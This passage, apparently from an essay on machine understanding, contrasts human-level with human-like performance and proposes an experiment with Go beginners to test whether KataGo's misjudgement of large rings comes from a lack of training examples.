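Ying and colleagues also distinguish *human-level* performance, which matches people's scores, from *human-like* performance, which includes matching their errors and uncertainty. A calculator is far above human level at arithmetic but not at all human-like. Neither comparison is enough to tell whether a machine understands, because we also need to know how people would do with the machine's experience and limits.

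Researchers can approximate this by taking knowledge away, as they did when they redrew the platform game, or by limiting what people can do. Go would be a good subject because it is easy to check our assumption that a beginner who knows the capture rule will see that it applies to a large ring. A teacher could explain the rule to two groups of beginners and have them practise on hundreds of positions, but include rings in only one group's positions. Both groups would then judge endangered rings, first at a glance and then with time to count.

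If the group that had never seen a ring did about as well as the other group, a lack of examples alone would be a poor explanation for KataGo's error. If that group failed even with time to count, people who learn from the same kind of games would share KataGo's error. If both groups failed only when judging at a glance, the comparison between people and the network would have been unfair.
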